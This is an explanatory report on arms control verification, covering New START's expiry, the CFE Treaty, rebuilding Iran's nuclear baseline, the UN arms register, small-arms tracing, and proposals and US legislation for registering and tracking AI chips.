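In its last full figures, for 1 September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The State Department wrote in its report for 2024 that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. By then the treaty's procedures for settling the question had stopped working, so Russia could not have proved that it stayed within the limit, even if it had.

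New START expired on 5 February 2026. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the two arms control analysts on the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), describes press reports of a handshake deal to respect the limits for six months while the two governments discussed a new treaty. He thinks each side could do more or less what it wanted, because the deal had no verification and no agreed definitions. The six months would have ended in August. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, is bleaker. It reports that the expiry left the two countries with no treaty limiting their arsenals, no unspoken understanding and no talks on a new agreement. It adds that Washington was not interested in Putin's offer to keep the old limits for a while, because China is expanding its arsenal, and would accept new arms control agreements only if China took part.

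Each side can still use its national technical means, but these replace only part of what it lost.

| Subject | What satellites and other sensors can still show | What the register and inspections added |
|---|---|---|
| Silos and submarines | Number and location, with submarines visible in port | Which launchers were empty or out of use |
| Bombers | Aircraft parked in the open | The identity of each bomber and whether it could carry nuclear weapons |
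| Mobile missiles | Bases and some of the launchers | The number on each missile and its reported moves |
| Spare missiles | Traffic at factories and depots | How many there were, and where |
| Warheads on a missile | How many a type can carry, from test flights | How many a particular missile was carrying |

The loss in the last row is probably the most serious. The United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its submarines to meet the limits, and Lewis believes the change was fairly easy to reverse. Reversing it on all 14 submarines would add 56 launchers. He also expects submarines to go back to sea with more warheads on their missiles, and he doubts Russia would know how many. The treaty's bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and hiding weapons from them have also lapsed.

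The CFE Treaty declined over a much longer period. Its members signed an updated version in 1999, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped accepting inspections. Four years later, the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their data. The other members kept exchanging lists and inspecting one another, so the register continued without its largest army. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the last full declaration NATO had received from Russia under the treaty was more than 14 years old. Other agreements had provided less detailed information in the meantime. Russia formally left the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it the same day.

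### Building a new baseline

A new baseline begins with a new declaration. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to send a special report without delay on the damaged facilities and the material in them. Iran and the IAEA would then discuss how to verify the report, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The inspectors would have to measure everything, because they can no longer assume that the material is where they last recorded it. But Rauf writes that the IAEA has records from late May and early June 2025 of how much declared material Iran had and what it consisted of, including an accurate count of the tagged storage cylinders. If inspectors find a cylinder with its tag intact, they can weigh it, measure the enrichment and compare the results with the old entry.

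Damaged cylinders would be much harder to account for. Suppose the 60% uranium was in 16 equal cylinders, and Iran presents 14 and reports that bombs burst the other two. Those two would have held about 55 kg, well over a significant quantity. Inspectors could look for pieces of the cylinders and measure the contamination in the rubble, but they would be unlikely to recover everything. If they found half of the 55 kg, they could not tell whether the rest had escaped into the air or been taken away by truck.

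The work would also be dangerous. Rauf warns of unexploded bombs and toxic, radioactive uranium compounds in the debris, which may also contain the plants' records. He suggests that IAEA teams help Iran recover the material, sort it by composition and enrichment, and set up new material balance areas. This would probably be faster than waiting for Iran to do it alone, but the agency would later have to check an account it had helped to write.

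Inspectors would have to use operating logs, transport records, old satellite images and interviews to reconstruct whatever the measurements could not establish. They took about two years to reconstruct South Africa's nuclear history, even though the buildings were undamaged and the government wanted to be believed. Grossi has proposed that Iran begin with small technical steps, and in October 2026 he suggested returning to the Cairo agreement.

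Inspectors have a total against which to check Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran presented about 441 kg and the old tags matched, they could be fairly confident that the stock was complete. They have no such total for centrifuges, because they don't know how many Iran's workshops have made since February 2021. Even if they counted every machine Iran showed them, they couldn't tell how many were missing.

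The United States and Russia could start again more easily. A limit on missiles applies to how many each side has now, so they could exchange new lists and check them within months, as they did in 1988. They would first have to agree again on what counts. Like any baseline, the new lists could omit missiles that either side had built and hidden during the gap.

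## Registers and markings without inspectors

Some registers have never had inspectors. Governments report their arms sales to the United Nations, and gun makers stamp serial numbers on rifles and keep records of the buyers, but no foreign team has the right to enter a depot and compare its weapons with the records. There are still two ways to check the entries. When one state sells weapons to another, both should report the sale, so anyone with both reports can compare them. And when police find an illegally held weapon, they can use its serial number to try to trace its last lawful owner.

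### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 with weapons it had mostly bought abroad, and afterwards many governments wanted earlier warning of such build-ups. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms. Each year the UN asks every member to report voluntarily, by 31 May, how many major weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year.

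The Register has seven categories. Five resemble those of the CFE Treaty, from battle tanks to attack helicopters, although the aircraft and helicopter categories now include armed drones. The other two are warships, and missiles with their launchers. The UN also asks states to report transfers of small arms such as rifles and machine guns. States may add figures for the weapons they hold and those they buy from their own factories, and a state that traded nothing can file a "nil" report.

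A typical entry is one line long. Poland's report for 2017, for example, had a line for 23 tanks exported to Czechia. The form has no field for serial numbers, so nobody can use it to track a particular tank.

In *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, Wezeman (2019), a researcher at SIPRI, counted 124 reports for 2001, the most for any year. For 2016 and 2017 there were fewer than 50. Participation has since partly recovered. In *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, Stohl and Bramlett (2025) found 77 reports for 2022 and 68 for 2024, the latter from about 35% of the UN's members. More reports for 2024 may have arrived after their count in October 2025.

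The gaps come from administrative problems as well as secrecy. States in South East Asia reported regularly for the first two decades and then mostly stopped. Wezeman (2024), in *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia*, found that their officials had little time between the UN's request and the deadline, changed jobs often and needed more training.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the Register still covers about 90% of the world's arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Importers report much less consistently. For 2017, nine of the ten largest exporters reported, but only three of the ten largest importers did. So for most sales, the Register has the seller's figure but no buyer's figure to check it against.

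### When buyer and seller disagree

Exporters' reports for 2017 had 306 lines, of which 81 concerned deliveries to states that had also reported. Wezeman could match only 20 of the 81, even though he counted numbers up to 25% apart as a match. From the importers' side, he matched 20 of 53 lines. So between 60% and 75% of the lines that should have had a counterpart had none.

Australia, for example, reported importing items in the missile category from the United States in 2017 but gave the number as "Not declared". The United States reported the number as four, so Australia's attempt to keep it secret failed. Wezeman suggests that states are especially reluctant to give figures for missiles because missiles are ammunition, and the size of a stock shows how long a country could fight.

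Many mismatches have more ordinary causes. The United States does not count weapons it leases or lends as exports, since it still owns them, but the recipient often reports them as imports. A shipment that leaves in one year and arrives in the next can be recorded under different years, as with the chemical trade figures. Governments also classify the same goods differently. SIPRI's *Transparency in Transfers of SALW* describes a case in which Poland and Jamaica reported one transfer of small arms under different subcategories.

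Because honest reports disagree so often, a false one does not stand out. If nearly every line matched, a missing import would be suspicious and someone might ask about it. With three-quarters of the export lines unmatched, a government that hid a purchase could blame the mismatch on different reporting dates or definitions. Unlike the OPCW, the Register has no inspectors and no procedure for settling which side is right.

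Comparing reports also fails if both sides leave the same thing out. In 2017 Russia delivered at least four T-72B3 tanks to Belarus. The delivery was public knowledge, and the tanks took part in an exercise a few months later, but neither country put them in its report. Wezeman thinks omissions like this could be mistakes or could be agreed between the two governments.

### Marking a rifle and tracing it

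Small arms are harder to count than tanks, and many of those in criminal or rebel hands were once lawfully held. Arms controllers call it diversion when such a weapon leaves lawful hands, for example when a soldier sells his rifle or thieves empty a police armoury. The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* small arms, usually called the International Tracing Instrument, is meant to help governments find out when diversion happened. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2005. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and Small Arms Survey (2006), a research project in Geneva, records that some of the experts who did the preparatory work would not support negotiating a legally binding text.

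The maker has to mark each weapon when it is made with the maker's name, the country and a serial number. A state may instead use simple symbols with a code, as long as they show others where the weapon was made. The mark goes on a part that the weapon cannot work without, such as the frame. Importing states should add a mark for their own country and, where possible, the year. States also undertake to mark the weapons of their armies and police, and any that they sell from government stocks to civilians.

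The marks must be easy to read and durable. A draft quoted in Scoop's *Illicit Weapons Report Gives Guidelines On Tracing* added that they should be recoverable "as far as technically possible". Stamping a number into steel deforms the metal underneath, so a laboratory can sometimes recover the number after a criminal has filed it off.

Each state decides how to keep its records, but Small Arms Survey gives the minimum periods as 30 years for manufacturing records and 20 years for all others, including import and export records. Rifles can outlast both periods. If police recover a rifle in 2026 that was made in 1990 and exported in 1992, the maker and the exporting state could both have lawfully thrown away the relevant files. Some states keep records for less than the Instrument's minimum. Greece, for example, has reported that its law requires manufacturing records to be kept for at least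 20 years.

Suppose police seize a rifle from smugglers. They first identify its model, maker and country of manufacture as well as its serial number, because factories in many countries have made near-copies of the same rifle, and two of them may have used the same number. The police then send a request through their national contact point, the office that handles such requests, to its counterpart in the country of manufacture. In the request, they describe the weapon, explain why they think it is illicit and state how they will use the answer.

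The manufacturing country looks up the number and replies that the factory sold the rifle to a foreign defence ministry in 2009. The police send a second request to that ministry's government, which finds that the army issued the rifle to a border garrison in 2011 but finds no later entry. The garrison is the last known lawful owner, so the rifle probably left lawful possession there between 2011 and the seizure. If the rifle had an import mark, the police could have sent their first request to the importing country.

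Investigators can use the answer to decide where to start asking questions, but it doesn't prove who is guilty. The garrison may have lost the rifle in battle, or passed it on lawfully to a police unit that kept no record. One trace is also weak evidence of a pattern, but if 40 rifles from the same seizure lead back to the same garrison, an exporting government has a good reason to stop supplying it. Investigators who find a smuggled AI chip could try to follow its serial number through sales records in much the same way.

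### Why traces fail

There is little public evidence on how often international traces succeed. The American firearms bureau has handled about 300,000 trace requests a year on average, some 40,000 of them for foreign police, but these figures do not show how many requests led to an owner.

A trace is fragile because every step has to work. If police identify the weapon correctly nine times in ten, and the same odds apply to finding the factory's record, finding the importer's record and getting a reply from each of the two governments, the whole trace succeeds only

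0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. These odds are invented, and they are probably generous for a country that keeps its records on paper.

UNIDIR's *The International Tracing Instrument* lists identification, marking and records among the persistent problems that have kept the Instrument from working fully. A Small Arms Survey guide sets similar priorities, including import marks, marks on government forces' weapons, computerised records and more precise tracing requests. A foreign government can refuse or delay answering a request, for instance to protect a criminal investigation or its national security. It is supposed to give reasons, but nobody can make it reply.

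New materials have made some of this harder. Small Arms Survey's *Precedent in the Making* (2012) reports that delegates at the first UN meeting of technical experts on the subject, in 2011, discussed how to stop criminals removing the marks from handguns with plastic frames. Plastic does not retain an impression of a removed number the way steel does. SEESAC, a UN-backed arms control centre for south-eastern Europe, reports that the UN Secretary-General now counts 3D printing among the complications. A gun printed at home has no factory record from which to start a trace.

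### The Arms Trade Treaty and confidential reports

The Arms Trade Treaty, which entered into force in December 2014, requires its members to report each year their exports and imports of small arms and of weapons in the Register's seven categories. For 2017, 61% of the states required to report under the treaty had done so by March 2019, while only 25% of UN members had reported to the voluntary Register.

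Compliance has fallen as the treaty has grown, as figures that Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, presented for the treaty's secretariat show:

| Year covered | Reports due | Reports received by August 2026 | Share received | Share of received reports not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 8% |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 35% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 30% |

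The last row will improve, because many states report late. New members also pull the rate down. The ATT Secretariat calculated that the rate for 2024 would have been 83% if only the 61 states that owed a report for 2015 were counted. Still, Stohl and Bramlett found 23 states that had never sent a report they owed, most of them very poor countries or small islands.

A member may ask the secretariat to show its report only to other members. The share of such confidential reports rose more than fourfold in five years and then levelled off at around 30%. Other members can still read them, as Russia could read the American list under New START. But in a system without inspectors, researchers and journalists do most of the checking, and they cannot compare the confidential reports.

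Secrecy about the figures cannot be the whole explanation, because for 2024 ten states filed confidentially under the treaty but publicly in the Register. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some wanted to hide their small arms trade. That could explain China's choice, since it published only its exports of major weapons, but not Brazil's or Lithuania's, since both also published figures for small arms.

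Fifteen of the 50 public reports for 2024 also left out information for commercial or security reasons, as the treaty allows. The Netherlands, for example, withheld the number of F-16s it had sent to Ukraine. Members may report either the transfers they authorised or those that took place. If an exporter licenses 100 vehicles and 40 arrive that year, the exporter can report 100 and the importer 40 without either breaking a rule.

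### A first step, or a burden on the honest

None of these systems could verify a limit. Suppose a treaty allowed a state 500 tanks, and the state had 480, imported 15 and built another 60. The state could report honestly to the Register and list only the 15 imports, because reporting holdings and domestic production is optional. A reader could not tell whether the state had 495 tanks or 555.

The case for starting with such a system is that governments will accept it and that it makes them collect data they might otherwise never gather. It also makes official figures public. France's report for 2017 listed more than 600 armoured vehicles exported to nine countries, with numbers that had not appeared elsewhere. The UN hoped the Register would grow into a full account of offensive weapons. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), which requests this year's reports, quotes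 a December 2025 resolution that changes the Register's scope again. But after more than 30 years, reporting to the Register is still voluntary. The Arms Trade Treaty made reporting compulsory for some states but did not add inspectors. It is also hard to show that reporting has led any state to buy fewer weapons.

The opposing argument is that openness puts honest governments at a disadvantage to secretive ones, because a state that reports its new missiles informs a neighbour that may report nothing in return. Only one of the 15 states that SIPRI counts in the Middle East sent a report for 2017, although warning of a build-up would be especially useful there.

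This objection is strong against importers' reports and weaker against exporters'. Of the 306 export lines for 2017, 153 described deliveries to states that had sent no report, so those purchases were disclosed anyway. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* argues that these systems would be almost worthless without the largest exporters' reports. A buyer that wants secrecy therefore needs a supplier willing to leave the sale out of its own report. In 2017 Russia delivered up to 15 fighter aircraft and 15 attack helicopters to Egypt but did not report them, and Egypt sent no report. Outsiders learned of the deliveries from the Russian media, the manufacturer and the president's office.

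## Building a register of AI chips

An AI chip is a processor designed for the enormous amount of arithmetic that large AI models need. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones. No treaty requires states to list their chips, but researchers have proposed several ways to do so, and the US Congress is close to passing a law that would let the Commerce Department keep a list of exported chips.

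### The main proposals

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described how a government could check that nobody had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. Inspectors would collect snapshots from some of the chips and compare them with the developer's records. A developer could evade these checks by using chips the inspectors did not know about, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone building up a large untracked stock.

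Baker would treat AI chips much as the IAEA treats nuclear material, with states declaring their high-end chips and the data centres that hold them. In an annex to his nuclear study, he considers three ways to cheat: sending chips to an undeclared site, running them there, and tampering with chips at a declared site. He proposes at least three layers of checks. By his rough calculations, the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than the costs that states have accepted for nuclear material. This estimate assumes that the rules cover only large-scale work in data centres and that consumer chips can't be used to get round them.

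Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. A country without a certificate could not import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, published a much stricter draft agreement in 2025. The agreement would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. States would find these groups and move them into such facilities, so inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

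Two other reports from 2025 focus on checking what declared chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from an Oxford research group, assumes that each state might do anything in its power to evade oversight. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and others, describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

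| Proposal | What states would declare | Who would hold the information | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | AI chips and their owners | A government or treaty inspectorate | Snapshots from a sample of chips |
| Baker | High-end chips and data centres | Treaty partners or an inspectorate | Visits, as in nuclear safeguards |
| Belfield | How they regulate advanced AI | National regulators, under an international agency | Certification before chips can be imported |
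| MIRI | Groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | A body set up by the treaty's members | Constant monitoring at declared facilities |

### Which chips count

American export rules define an advanced chip mainly by a performance score, much as the CFE Treaty defined a tank by its weight and gun. The score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The main threshold, set in 2023, is 4,800.

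A designer can aim just below such a threshold. After the first American export controls in 2022, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower connections between chips, which put them outside the rules. Officials extended the rules to cover these versions a year later. A treaty would need some way to update its definition at least as quickly, and every party would have to agree to each change.

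The definition also determines how many people have to report. If it covered powerful graphics cards for video games, the register would have to include millions of private owners. The version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House of Representatives in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as ordinary central processors and network switches. This makes the list manageable, but someone could still link gaming cards together to train a model. Such a system would be slower and more awkward to run, and Baker's cost estimate is based on the assumption that it would not be good enough to matter.

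### From a training limit to a number of chips

Inspectors can only decide how many chips to check once they know how many missing chips would matter. That number depends on the size of the training run that a treaty is meant to prevent. Researchers measure this size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run.

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it achieves 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, it delivers

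10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 320.

Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved just enough of them to an undeclared site to do one such run. Inspectors can use the sampling formula for missile registers to work out how many entries they must check at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

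| Secret training run | Chips missing | Entries to check out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 94 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 936 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 9,300 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a year | 80 | 37,000 |

Lowering the limit by a factor of 100 makes the sample about 100 times as large. A cheater can also use fewer chips by training for longer. The last row shows that a run spread over a year needs only a quarter as many. If the next generation of chips is twice as fast, a cheater will need only half as many missing chips, and inspectors will have to double the sample to keep the same chance of detection.

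The same arithmetic helps explain why MIRI set its threshold so low. A group of 16 chips at the assumed speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But five groups of 16, each below the threshold, could get there in about a year if their owners managed to link them.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Some honestly declared chips will be broken, switched off or in transit for repair. If 2% of them cannot be found on the day of the inspection, a sample of 9,300 will include about 186 of these and only about three that someone has diverted. Inspectors would have to investigate all 189. In the sample of 94, they would find about two chips missing for ordinary reasons and three that had been diverted. A register could therefore give fairly clear evidence about a 10²⁶ run, but for a 10²⁴ run the diverted chips would be hard to tell apart from routine absences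 unless owners reported those absences promptly.

### The identity a chip already has

The American laboratories spent years developing tags for missiles, partly because the missiles had no identity that a machine could read. Many recent AI chips already have such an identity. The manufacturer puts a secret number, or key, into the chip's circuits and publishes a matching public key. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random message. The chip signs the message with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The secret key never leaves the chip, and because each message is new, an old signature can't be reused.

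This is close to the electronic tag that Fetter and Garwin described, but it has the important advantage that the key is inside the object the treaty limits, whereas their tag had to be attached to a weapon and someone might move it. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, companies already use the technology commercially, and researchers have demonstrated it for AI security with Nvidia's H100.

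A printed serial number on a circuit board or server is much weaker than the key. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told Transformer that smugglers typically import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them to China. A new label would fool an inspector who checks only the printed number, but it would not change the key.

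The key has weaknesses of its own. If a laboratory extracted it, another computer could answer in the chip's place. Such attacks have succeeded on other secure chips, and a state could spend years on the problem with as many sample chips as it liked. As with the American missile tags, the strength of the evidence that a key is secure depends on how thoroughly people have tried to steal it. An inspector also has to trust that the manufacturer has not kept a copy of the key or issued the same one twice. Neither China nor the United States is likely to trust the other's chip makers, such as Nvidia or Huawei, on this.

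### Finding out where a chip is

A chip's identity is more useful if inspectors can connect it to a place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning among the options, but a receiver works poorly inside a large metal building, and false signals can make it report the wrong location. Most attention has gone to a method that estimates location from the time a message takes to travel.

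A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

200 × *t*/2 kilometres

away, since the signal has to go there and back. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is supposed to be somewhere in Malaysia. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Southern China is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. Even a signal travelling at the full speed of light could not have come from farther than 1,500 kilometres.

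A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. So a chip in China can't pass for one in Malaysia unless someone has stolen its key and put it in a computer near the server. Most errors are false alarms, in which a slow network, for example, makes a legally located chip appear too far away. Commerce would have to investigate these cases. The method also can't distinguish between nearby places on either side of a border, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

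A missing reply is harder to interpret. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and still use it, because a cluster can train a model without an outside connection. The missing reply shows that something is wrong with the register entry, but not whether the chip is in China, in a warehouse or thrown away. Inspectors would then have to visit, and they would face the familiar problem of a host that delays or refuses access.

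American officials have also tried hiding separate trackers in shipments, according to people in the server trade who spoke to Reuters, whose story I-Connect007 summarises. Most were in the packaging, but in one case in 2024 they were inside the servers. Some were about the size of a smartphone. These trackers can reveal a smuggling route, but they are a poor basis for a register because anyone who finds one can throw it away.

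### Sale, repair and scrap

As with missiles, the total stays correct only if inspectors can check what enters and leaves the stock. Production is the easiest part to check because a handful of factories, chiefly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the most advanced chips. Baker notes that the supply chain is far more concentrated than the one for uranium. Inspectors could record each chip's key before it left the factory, much as the teams at Votkinsk monitored missiles leaving the plant.

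The United States has already begun to use this bottleneck. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), under a Commerce Department rule that took effect in November 2026, chip factories and packaging companies need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips whose designers the department has not approved or authorised. The rule gives American officials a say over who receives the chips, but it does not create a count that others can check, and it largely does not reach factories in China.

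Once chips leave the factory, they pass from the designer to a server maker, then to a distributor, a data centre company and perhaps a second-hand buyer. A workable register would probably need both sides of every sale to report it, so that the register's keeper could match the two reports. Experience with the UN Register suggests that many reports would not match, because the two sides would use different dates or definitions. Requiring both sides to give the same unique identifier for each chip would help, since two reports about one chip could not then be mistaken for reports about different chips.

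If the register covered a million chips and a fifth of them changed hands or location each year, it would receive about 550 reports a day, compared with six a day under New START. Computers can handle this volume easily, especially if companies report whole servers at once, but people would have to follow up the errors.

 

An owner could keep working chips off the register by reporting them as scrap, and the records would show none missing. Chips fail, and companies replace working ones after a few years because newer models use less electricity. If 5% of a million chips fail each year, owners will report 50,000 losses, which is more than enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. New START and the CFE Treaty required states to leave the remains of weapons on view. Chips are small enough for owners to hand over every dead one, but a dead chip cannot prove its identity by signing a message.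 Inspectors would have to identify it by its markings or some physical feature, and an owner might hand in worthless chips with copied labels.

### The stock already sold

Nvidia and its competitors sold chips for years before anyone proposed a register. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) wrote that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who possessed AI chips after export. The owners would therefore have to make the first declaration, which is when they could most easily leave chips out.

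Inspectors would have a supplier's list to work from, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's Scuds. Chip manufacturers know how many chips they made and who first bought them. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles. If chip inspectors did much worse and failed to trace 1% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 would be enough for about 30 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of one run of 10²⁶.

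Some of the missing chips would already be in China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate is based on press reports of individual deals and other indirect evidence.

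A Financial Times investigation, as reported by Transformer, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year. This is close to the median for 2024, but the match may be a coincidence, since the price is a guess and the periods differ. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These are only allegations, but they suggest that a single network can be large.

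Nvidia disagrees. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company's position was that the authorities and the media had found a "negligible" amount compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even if that comparison is fair, a register needs a different one, between the smuggled chips and the computing power needed for a prohibited training run. The median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The lowest estimate would not be enough for one, but it would cover about 30 runs of 10²⁴. Whether smuggling has already ruined a future baseline therefore depends heavily on the limit the treaty sets.

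### Compared with missiles

| Feature | Missiles under New START | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A few known factories | A few known factories for the best chips |
| Owners | Two governments | Companies, universities and governments in many countries |
| Size | Needs a silo, submarine or heavy truck | Fits in a suitcase |
| Working life | Decades | Often only a few years |
| Records before the treaty | Each military had its own inventory | Scattered sales records |
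| Signs of a hidden stock | Launchers, crews, test flights | Electricity use, cooling, purchases |

The first row strongly favours a chip register, and most of the others count against it. How much they matter again depends on the number of chips. Suppose each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A secret site with 32,000 chips would need about 45 megawatts, and so a large power connection and cooling equipment that satellites could see. A site with 320 chips would need about 450 kilowatts, and its owner could pass it off as a small factory.

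Baker also points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of the uranium dust that can expose an enrichment plant. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would have to rely more on intelligence agencies, purchase records and people willing to talk.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing in legislation to a chip register, but news reports differ on whether it would force companies to track their chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the bills before Congress would require location trackers on some chips. Eastland, writing for Bloomberg, described a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

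Part of the confusion comes from the bill having been revised. The original version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) published by Rep. Huizenga's office, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require chips to have mechanisms "that implement location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, whose summary still describes the original requirement.

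The June 2026 text that Huizenga offered is broader. Within a year of the law's enactment, Commerce must require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. Any of the following would qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chip is supposed to be
- regular statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
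- timed messages from a landmark server
- another method that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce can choose different methods for different regions and companies, so this version requires verification and permits location tracking, but does not require that every chip be tracked. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware or a switch that would disable a smuggled chip. Chips inside the United States are exempt. Commerce can waive the requirements if it finds, among other things, that they unduly burden American competitiveness.

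The register is optional. Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips with the location and current user of each, and may require anyone who designs, makes or sells them to supply the information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal training, also noticed that the March version called for "periodic" audits and did not require them to be random or at short notice. The June text has the same wording, so a company that knows the date of an audit in advance can bring chips back for it.

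The June text is also weaker than the March one on reporting. The March passage Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report chips that failed verification, but under the June text the rule "may include" one.

The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained it. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that it had changed very little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not released the final wording of this one, so details such as the optional record could still differ.

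### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia has meanwhile started something similar. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The company told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether this would help against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, days before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of the providers' chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

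The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a much larger inventory than any missile treaty had, but a small part of the market. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Commerce had approved licences for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone, although none had shipped by then. A customer that planned to smuggle chips would try to avoid the software, so the chips it covers are probably not the ones most at risk of being smuggled.

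The announcement weakened the industry's main technical objection. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Cost may not be a strong objection either, since Infobae reports that a Washington research centre found timed messages the cheapest of the bill's options. Infobae also reports that MIT Technology Review called them the hardest to evade.

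The industry's commercial worry is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may prefer a chip that does not report to the American government, and a rule that drove them to Chinese suppliers would leave more of the world's chips off any American list. Software that reports a chip's location also gives hackers one more thing to attack. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could run, which would give customers much more to fear than a location check.

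### Export control or treaty register

Even if Commerce used all its powers under the Act, the resulting register would differ from the New START database in who gives and who receives information. The United States would collect and keep data on chips in other countries, but it would declare nothing about its own chips, and no foreign inspector could visit an American data centre. Such a register could help officials catch smugglers, but China could not use it to check that the United States was keeping to a limit.

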